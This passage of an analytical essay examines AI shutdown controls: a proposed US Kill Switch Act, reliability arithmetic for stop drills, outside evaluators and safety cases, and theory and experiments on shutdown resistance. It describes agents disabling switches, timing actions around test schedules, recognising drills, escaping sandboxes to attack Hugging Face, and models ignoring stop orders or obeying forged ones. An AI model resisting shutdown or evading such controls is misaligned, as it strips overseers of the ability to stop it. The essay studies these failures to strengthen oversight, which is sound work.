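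Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that each company would carry out a shutdown order itself, and the Department of Homeland Security would have no direct access to its servers. The Act would therefore create no single switch for an attacker to use. An attacker would have to break into a company's controls or forge a government order. Companies that run models on their own servers already have such controls, as Anthropic's withdrawal showed, so the added risk comes mostly from forged orders and any new systems a company builds to comply.

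Requiring two people to approve a stop would reduce the risk of sabotage without necessarily causing much delay. Suppose ten employees can order a stop, and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance each year of taking over any given employee's account. If the attacker needs only one account, the chance of a malicious stop is about 10 per cent a year. If the attacker needs two, it falls to about 0.4 per cent. Suppose also that each employee has an even chance of answering within five minutes in an emergency. The chance that at least one of the ten answers in time is then 99.9 per cent, and the chance that at least two do is 98.9 per cent. These figures assume independence, but a single deceptive email could compromise several accounts at once. A company might still let one person stop a single session, where a mistaken or malicious stop does little damage.

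Abuse by the government is a more serious objection, because an official can misuse the power without breaking in. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says the measure is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" or to create problems that nobody can anticipate. The June order lends this worry some support. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cybersecurity abilities. The Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the order, and Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an earlier blacklisting. This does not prove that the government acted out of hostility, but without published standards, outsiders could not rule it out.

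Yet the same episode weakens the case for having no law on stopping AI. The Commerce Department most likely relied on export-control rules, which let it impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. Rozenshtein considers this legally plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet clearly counts as an export. Officials may therefore already have a way to stop a model, with fewer safeguards than the Kill Switch Act would provide. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

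The bill has safeguards against unjustified orders, but they are fairly weak. An order must be proportionate, and the Secretary must report it to Congress. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request fails automatically if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. Asking the Secretary to reconsider does not suspend the order. That makes sense if the danger is real, because suspending it would give an agent time to do more damage, but an unjustified order could keep a model offline for weeks. An order that expired after a few days unless a court renewed it would protect companies better and still allow a fast stop. The bill would not prevent the government from using export controls instead.

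A company that defeats a stop order in court may still face another one. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months, and a court blocked the suspension for treating every rig as equally dangerous. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court later held that this did not violate the ruling, which covered only the first order.

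### Vague triggers and dependent services

Frazier and Klaassen (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who could order a shutdown but much vaguer about when one would be justified. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program arguably pursues a goal its developer did not intend, and this happens often enough that a Secretary could find a "loss-of-control scenario" at almost any large AI company.

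The proportionality requirement limits how severe an order may be, so supporters can reply with some force that a trivial lapse would not justify a shutdown. But a company would still have to obey a minor order that was pointless. Supporters can also reasonably object that a narrow list would miss dangers nobody has foreseen. A better trigger would combine the broad definition with evidence of serious danger, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's computers or to the model's own weights. An official can check a log for such access, whereas an unintended goal may be a matter of interpretation.

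A justified stop can also cause harm if hospitals, banks or power companies depend on the model. The Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider this risk when writing the rules on shutdown capability. The rules might require throttling before suspension, or a way to move essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. However, the bill's section on emergency orders does not repeat the point about critical infrastructure and requires only that orders be proportionate to the incident. Backups would be of little use if the earlier version had the same fault, or if several services switched to the same backup at once and overloaded it.

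Other industries plan for what happens after a stop. When the U.S. aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the type's second fatal crash, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. It lifted the ban 20 months later, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez finds no comparable process in AI law. Without conditions for resuming service, a company cannot know what it has to fix, and an official may keep a model offline because nobody wants to be responsible for allowing it back.

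Thierer also doubts that the government could use the Act quickly enough in an emergency, and the bill's deadlines support his doubt. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and the Secretary would then have to consult two other officials before issuing an order. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator access in less than a day. A government order could still matter if a company refused to stop a system or did not believe the evidence against it.

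Thierer also warns that companies may treat the legal minimum as enough and stop competing on safety. That could happen if the rules required only that a switch exist. It would be less likely if the rules also specified how quickly the switch had to work and required companies to demonstrate this regularly.

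## Testing whether the controls work

Demonstrating a shutdown switch under normal conditions may reveal little about how it would perform in an emergency. Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades. They use safety instrumented systems, which combine sensors, logic and valves to halt a process when, for example, the pressure in a vessel rises too high. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches to these systems and say that anyone ordering a shutdown also needs to know how to verify that it worked.

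### Failure on demand

A shutdown valve is open nearly all the time. If it rusts in that position, production continues as usual, and nobody notices until someone tests the valve or an emergency requires it to close. Engineers therefore rate such equipment by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed.

Suppose that unnoticed failures occur at a constant rate λ, and that staff test the valve at regular intervals of length *T* and immediately repair any fault they find. The chance that the valve fails during one interval is about λ*T*. The failure is equally likely to happen at any point in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. If emergencies come at random times, the chance that one finds the valve broken is

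PFD ≈ λ*T*/2.

A valve that fails unnoticed once per 100,000 hours fails about once every eleven years. With yearly tests, 8,760 hours apart, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.00001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 4.4 per cent. With monthly tests, 730 hours apart, it is about 0.37 per cent. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four grades by their PFD, and by this measure the change from yearly to monthly testing alone moves the valve from the lowest grade to the next one up.

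For AI systems, the formula would give a badly misleading PFD because it depends on assumptions that an AI agent can violate. Tests take little effort, so an operator could order a test session to stop every hour. At the same failure rate, this would reduce the calculated PFD to 0.0005 per cent.

Relying on repeated shutdown tests assumes that the tests reveal every hidden fault. Ending a test session shows that the stop command arrives, but it may not show whether tasks that an agent has delegated to other processes also stop. If the test doesn't check those tasks, a fault in stopping them would go undetected however often the operator ran it.

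The formula also treats failures as independent, which matters when a plant installs two valves in case one fails. If staff test both valves once a year and the failures are independent, the chance that both are broken in an emergency is (λ*T*)²/3, or about 0.26 per cent. But if a tenth of each valve's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a faulty batch of parts, those failures add about 0.44 percentage points. Two AI shutdown controls that depend on the same login system could also fail together.

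Finally, failures have to be independent of emergencies. Rust meets this condition because it doesn't spread faster when the pressure is about to rise, but an agent that plans to do something forbidden has a reason to disable the switch first. If it succeeds one time in five, the PFD in these emergencies is at least 20 per cent, whether the operator tests monthly or hourly, because the agent disables the switch after the last test. People can break the assumption too, as attackers did when they tried to reprogram the safety controllers at the Saudi petrochemical plant.

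An agent that cannot touch the switch might still exploit the test schedule. With yearly tests, the chance that the valve is broken averages 4.4 per cent, but it rises from almost zero just after a test to more than 8 per cent just before the next one. An agent that waited until then would nearly double its chance of escaping a stop. More frequent tests reduce this advantage, but they do not prevent sabotage.

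### What clean drills prove

Plant engineers can estimate the failure rate λ from long records of similar valves. Nobody has comparable records for AI agents, so an operator has to run drills and count the failures. In a realistic drill, staff would order a stop without warning while an agent was working, then check whether everything the agent had started shut down within the time limit.

As with the runs in Nayebi's test, if each drill fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean drills in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is

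*p*<sub>max</sub> ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 drills without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent or higher, a run of 300 clean drills would happen at most about 5 per cent of the time.

Establishing that a failure rate is small takes many drills. An operator who needs to show a rate below one in ten thousand has to run about 30,000 drills without a failure. At one drill every ten minutes, day and night, that would take about seven months. The developer may well have released a new model by then, and drills on the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

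A single failure in 300 drills raises the upper bound to about 1.6 per cent. If engineers then fix the fault, the system has changed, and strictly they should start counting again from zero. The staff may be tempted to dismiss the failed drill as badly designed and leave it out. An outside checker who sees every drill can prevent this.

The bound applies only to emergencies that resemble the drills. Suppose that in one real emergency in ten, the agent has already copied itself to another company's servers, and that the switch always fails in these cases, which no drill included. After 300 clean drills, the overall failure rate could still be as high as 10.9 per cent. Running 3,000 clean drills would lower that figure only to 10.1 per cent, so the operator would do much better to design a drill for the missing case.

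A convincing drill is hard to design because models can recognise tests, and an agent that recognises a drill may comply only until it ends. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists test recognition among the limits of evaluating a finished model.

Operators can also test the controls by having somebody try to defeat them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company restructured its research systems after the attack on Hugging Face, so that frontier models train without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models now continuously try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries, or contact agents that OpenAI wants to isolate them from.

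This kind of testing comes closer to the threat from a strategic agent than routine drills do. But the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to it, because attackers learn from each attempt instead of drawing their attempts at random. Three hundred failed attacks show that attackers with a certain amount of skill and time did not find a way out. A more capable model might find one on its first attempt. Using models as the attackers also carries some risk, because a model that had the goal of escaping later would have a reason to hide any weakness it found.

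### Who does the checking

A company that tests its own shutdown switch can choose easy drills and decide which results to publish. Governments and companies have proposed several kinds of review, most of them by outsiders.

| Arrangement | What reviewers examine | Does it bind? | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's order and recommendations | Shutdown plans, safety frameworks, risk reports | Not unless the legislature acts | None |
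| Illinois's annual audits | AI developers, every year from 2028 | Yes, from 2028 | None yet |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Left largely to each company | No, it is a voluntary pledge | None of its own |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents, safety practices | No law requires it | Earlier METR reviews, with more to come |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Specific claims about safety | No law requires it | Reports planned |
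| OpenAI's safety cases | Whether a large training run should continue | Only as company policy | Apparently none |

California has proposed the most direct check on shutdown. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials for recommendations on requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation continuously verifying that it works. The order itself imposed no duty on companies. Under the recommendations, published in November, every large developer would need a tested emergency shutdown plan, which an independent evaluator would check, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Developers would also have to look for ways the shutdown could fail, such as a model resisting it, a model copying its weights elsewhere, or outsiders gaining access to the controls. The PFD formula leaves out these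 failures, so the requirement would improve on routine testing.

Under the recommendations, companies would have to prove that they comply with the rules, and evaluators would not have to prove a violation. This matters when there is little evidence. Ten drills without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. If evaluators had to prove a violation, they would have nothing to report after those drills, but a company that had to prove its switch reliable would need to run many more.

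The recommendations are also meant to make evaluators independent. Licensed organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state could revoke licences and might assign evaluators to companies itself. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them. An evaluator who did not depend on the company for the next assignment would feel less of that pressure.

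These checks are still some way off. A law signed in September gives California until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations. Wiblin adds that there are still too few qualified evaluators to audit every company in depth, and that any law passed in 2027 would by default take effect only in January 2028.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company runs its models, including whether its monitors cover every deployment and how staff react to worrying behaviour. Testing a finished model would not have revealed that OpenAI's monitoring of research workloads was limited or that its staff misjudged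 an alert.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. The team has six members, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, and Anthropic's staff may share almost anything with them except user data, legal information and details of model architecture. METR is to publish its assessments, and Anthropic can ask it to redact information in a few predefined categories but cannot veto publication. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

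These terms are fairly strong for a voluntary arrangement, though Anthropic chose the evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent of the company they examine, but another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Accenture may still do honest work, but a favourable verdict from METR would be more convincing.

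OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and considers their investigations valuable, but points out that they will not have the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord leaves companies considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate, so a company can keep its pledge with a fairly narrow review.

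Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims and publish the outcome. This method suits a set of controls well. For example, OpenAI says that it monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. An evaluator could search the company's systems for an unmonitored deployment of this kind, and a single example would refute the claim. The claim that a model would never resist being stopped is much harder to verify, because no search can cover every situation the model might face.

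### Safety cases

A safety case, already used in the nuclear and aviation industries, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI described full safety cases as a long-term goal because models gain new abilities as they improve, which makes a rigorous argument difficult. By November it had added safety cases to its own process, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

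Drill results could form part of such a case. A company might claim that its staff can halt every agent in a training run within ten minutes, and support this with successful drills, failed attempts to defeat the controls, and a complete list of places where the agents can store files or run programs. Showing that the list is complete may be the hardest part, because agents can use outside accounts that staff do not know about, as they did in July.

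OpenAI also proposes that several senior managers review the safety case and that any one of them be able to veto the training run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Under the proposal, the managers responsible for the run would be held accountable for its safety in their performance reviews. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI, and the company does not appear to have published a completed safety case that outsiders could examine.

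Under the same proposal, a training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time. This would protect against everyone overlooking an alert, but not against a mistaken all-clear like the one on 27 June.

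## Whether an agent will accept being stopped

Tests of a shutdown control are much easier to trust if the agent has no reason to interfere with it. Shutdown resistance is behaviour that lets a system avoid or delay being shut down. Some researchers expect it from almost any capable agent, while others think the arguments for this are incomplete. In experiments on language models, the rate of resistance has ranged from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model and its instructions.

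### The argument from instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, it would have a reason to disable its off-switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". More generally, Bostrom expects agents with very different final goals to converge on some of the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring money, because these aims help achieve a wide range of goals. Staying in operation is one of these aims, which suggests that agents with most goals would try to avoid shutdown.

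Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals at once. If a machine wants to fetch coffee and also to respect its owner's wishes, resisting shutdown serves one goal and harms the other. Predicting which will prevail requires knowing the agent's goals and how it weighs them. He adds that arguments about human extinction need a stronger claim, that agents would resist shutdown even when continuing would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would interfere with many goals, including fetching coffee.

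Both objections are sound, but they only partly reassure operators. An agent that gives enough weight to people's wishes will accept being stopped, but operators want shutdown controls partly because they can't be sure that an agent gives them that weight. And a leaked customer database, unlike a catastrophe, would hinder very few of the goals an agent might have.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar examined how likely an agent is to resist shutdown in a situation it never met in training. They used reward functions, which assign a number to each state the agent can be in, and assumed that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. If a function makes the agent prefer to shut down in the new situation, it can be altered by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for some other new state to which the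 agent can keep returning. The altered function fits the training equally well, but if the agent is patient enough, shutting down is no longer its best choice. If there are nine such states, every function that favours shutdown has nine equally likely counterparts that don't, so the chance that the agent favours shutdown is at most one in ten.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. That assumption would imply that a person who had never come across an unattended albino snake is as likely to steal it as to walk away. People generalise from what they have learned about theft, and language models also generalise, though imperfectly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values is weak evidence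 of what it will do with the values it has. This is convincing, because developers do not pick reward functions at random. But Thorstad agrees that it would be sensible to include more shutdown requests in training, since an agent can generalise only from experience it has had.

### Thornley's theorem

Thornley asks what an agent would do if it could influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button. Suppose the chance of a press is 50 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone. The agent can lower the chance to 10 per cent by interfering or raise it to 90 per cent by provoking a press. It values a future in which it keeps running at 10 and one in which it shuts down at 2. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, interfering is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2, and provoking a press is worth 2.8. The agent therefore interferes. If it valued shutdown at 10 and running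 at 2, it would provoke a press instead.

Thornley proves a general version that doesn't require the agent to put numbers on its futures. In Thorstad's presentation, the theorem rests on six assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
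- It favours a higher chance of whatever it likes better.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes that it likes equally.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what results.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the future without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent that prefers the future with a press will try to cause it. Thornley proves two further theorems and concludes that such agents will often interfere even when they have to give something up to do so. In the example, interfering would be worthwhile if the agent gave up less than 3.2.

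Thorstad accepts the first five assumptions for the sake of argument and focuses on the sixth. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks but drops them when told to. Thornley's model includes a shutdown button, but nobody asks the agent to shut down. If a person does ask before the agent chooses, the agent may conclude that carrying on is dangerous, because people usually have a reason for asking. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also prefer obeying the request to defying it, so it no longer satisfies the sixth assumption.

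This reply works best when the request to stop comes before the agent has interfered with the button. An agent could interfere with the button days before anybody wants to press it, when it has no request to learn from. To leave the button alone, it would have to care about requests people might make later. Even when the request comes first, what the agent learns from it depends on how far it trusts the person's judgement.

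### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied this question with a simple model. A robot wants whatever is best for a person and is considering an action, but it does not know the action's value to her, *U*. It can act at once without consulting her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer to her by proposing the action and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off.

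Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot instead defers to a person who never makes a mistake, she allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch enabled.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a faultless person is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be bad, deferring is strictly better. The size of the incentive is

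Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · Pr(*U* < 0) },

where E stands for the expected value. In the example this is the smaller of 6 and 4.

Now suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. She allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*. This is better than acting at once only while *e* is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks that the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least one half, deferring beats acting only while

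*e* < 1 − *p*.

The robot will defer only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong if it acts. A robot that is 99 per cent sure it is right will defer only to somebody who errs less than once in a hundred decisions. A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring to a faultless person, and loses by deferring to anyone who makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person signals a preference to the robot. In that model, if the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

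A machine should sometimes not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off-switch. For adults, they assume that mistakes are more common when little is at stake. In their model, a person allows an action worth *U* points to her with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, she decides wrongly about 45 per cent of the time when one point is at stake, but only 12 per cent of the time when ten points are. This favours deference because her worst mistakes are rare. Real overseers can also err when a great deal is at stake, as OpenAI's staff did when they let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

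False alarms give an agent another reason to doubt a stop. The monitor in the earlier example stopped about 105 harmless sessions for each dangerous one. An agent that knew this and cared only about the total benefit to people would accept automatic stops only if the harm from a dangerous session were more than about 105 times the good from a harmless one. A break-in at a hospital easily meets this condition, but a minor breach of the rules may not.

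Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't tell which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, more uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer but made the robot less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for agents that can do almost anything on a computer.

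### When people are mistaken or know less

A very small error rate can remove the incentive to defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It believes that the booking is worth something between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice answers correctly, asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But her answer may mislead the assistant, either because it mishears her or because she is lying, perhaps even to herself. If that happens with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant does better by not asking once ε is above about 1.2 per cent.

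Hearing Alice's answer would still never leave the assistant worse off if it could then act as it chose. With an error rate of 2 per cent, it could hear her answer and then book the hotel whatever she said. An agent can therefore want to know what people think and still have no reason to obey them.

Neth also doubts that every agent would want more information. The off-switch result assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly when it learns something. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may rationally avoid information because it might be misleading. Designers also cannot easily build an agent that always revises its beliefs correctly, since the exact calculations are intractable.

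An agent is arguably right to ignore an order that is probably a mistake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who found that an agent with a good model of what a person wants can serve that person better than one that follows every instruction literally. Neth grants that this reasoning looks acceptable if the agent starts with reasonable beliefs. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. If deference depends on the agent's initial beliefs about people's wishes, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Carey's CIRL scenarios revealed the same weakness.

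Even a person who never reasons badly may know less than the agent does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that helps a person delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code that works properly on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

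| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person must decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she allows it, and the overall average is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore includes bypassing the person, even though she is perfectly rational and the assistant has exactly the same goals.

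If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss to a rational person who knows everything it knows. Giving the person only part of the missing information never makes the best achievable result worse, but it can change the best policy so that the agent defers less often. An operator who improves an agent's logs can therefore better judge when to stop it, but cannot assume that the agent will be more willing to wait.

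### Designing an agent that accepts a stop

Soares and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to resist by adjusting the agent's goal. In the button example, the agent valued running at 10 and shutdown at 2. If its designers add 8 to the value of shutdown, the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a press. But it also has no reason to keep the button working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe such an agent as at best indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. It would disable the button if that made its task even slightly easier. It also treats a press much like a lightning strike and learns nothing from it.

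Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. His condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), requires that the agent have a preference between two futures only if they last equally long. For example, it would rather collect three coins than two in a five-step run, but it has no preference between a five-step run and a two-step run. This avoids the weakness of indifference, which is that a small bonus added to one of two equally good options makes the agent choose that option. With incomplete preferences, the agent may still have no preference after the bonus is added.

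Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The researchers wanted them to choose at random among the possible lengths of a run and measured this with a score for neutrality,

−Σ Pr(*l*) log<sub>2</sub> Pr(*l*),

where the sum covers every possible length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each of them half the time scores 1, and an agent that always chooses the longer one scores 0. The trained agents came close to the maximum for neutrality and also collected nearly as many coins as possible for the length of each run.

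A neutral agent in this test still delays its shutdown about half the time, which would be unacceptable in an emergency. The design is more promising where resisting takes effort or resources, because an agent with no preference for a longer run has no reason to spend either on getting one. The design also gives up useful work that a longer run would allow, a loss that Thorstad calls a safety tax.

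Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers an agent whose primary goal is to be shut down and whose secondary goal is a useful task. The agent works inside two nested sandboxes, with a shutdown button between them. Its designers make the inner sandbox just weak enough that any worrying ability would let the agent out. The agent therefore does its task while it is too weak to reach the button, and shuts itself down if it becomes dangerous. Conitzer also suggests a public web page that ends the run as soon as the agent visits it. If OpenAI's agents had been given this goal and had known of such a page, they would have had a reason to shut themselves down as soon as they reached the public internet, before they attacked Hugging Face.

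Conitzer's informal proof assumes that designers foresee every dangerous ability, that abilities do not grow in large jumps between one tested system and the next, and that the agent presses the button at once instead of first securing its shutdown in some other way. The design also requires developers to stop building stronger systems when one shuts itself down. This may be the least realistic assumption, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the product stays on. Soares and colleagues identified another danger, that an agent unable to reach its button might do harm so that people press it.

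These designs can be combined. Conitzer presents the shutdown goal as an addition to other safety methods. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining the three. Non-Archimedean utilities rank some goods above any amount of others, so an agent with them could value accepting a stop above any amount of finished work.

### Experiments on language models

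These theories describe agents with definite preferences, and it isn't clear how well they fit a language model. Experimenters can observe what a model does when somebody tries to stop it. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. They gave each model a list of mathematics problems and told it partway through that its next request for a problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still went on to answer later problems.

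According to Thorstad's summary, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when their instructions did not tell them to allow it. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials when the message added that it should allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the message said that this instruction took priority over all others. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey when the experimenters put the instruction in the system prompt, where developers usually set a model's standing rules.

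The high rates don't necessarily mean that the models wanted to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* concluded from Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in the same test that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When the prompt stated that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad reports that it also disappeared in three leading models when the experimenters said they would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival would have had more reason to resist after hearing that.

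The finding fits the argument from instrumental convergence fairly well, since Russell's coffee machine also resists only to finish its task. But it suggests a much simpler remedy than a new theory of preferences, which is to tell the model clearly that a stop takes priority over its task. Thorstad adds that the experiment covered a single harmless task, and that the persistent resistance came mostly from one of the thirteen models. He is right that the experiment is weak evidence about catastrophes. An operator still has to worry about such resistance, because an agent that ignores a stop to finish some sums may also ignore one while deleting the wrong files.

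*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on a wider range of work. It inserted a request to stop into records of partly completed tasks and observed how the model responded. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. The tasks came from two collections of programming problems, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a set of recorded sessions with real developers. Each of the seven models faced six versions of the request at each of ten points in 50 tasks or sessions from each source, for 63,000 tests in total.

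The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. On Terminal-Bench 2, Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without signatures, and another with a forged stop request hidden in a file or other data that the model read while working.

| Model | Ignored or refused a genuine request, signature check available | The same, no signature check | Stopped for a forged request |
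|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, models that usually obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey forged ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for most of the forgeries, the same mistake made by the agent that shut itself down for a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. Qwen ignored all the forgeries but also carried on after almost half of the genuine requests. Giving an agent a reliable way to recognise genuine orders makes it more obedient and may also make it harder to sabotage, although the experimenters did not repeat the forgery test with signatures.

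Authentication doesn't remove every failure. On SWE-chat, about 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine. Models often gave mundane reasons for failing to stop. On Terminal-Bench 2, they called the request suspicious in 39 per cent of failures and put the task first in 22 per cent. When one order to stop mentioned that Kimi K3's token budget was nearly used up, the model wrote "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A written reason may not be the real cause, but these reasons are consistent with Google DeepMind's explanation.

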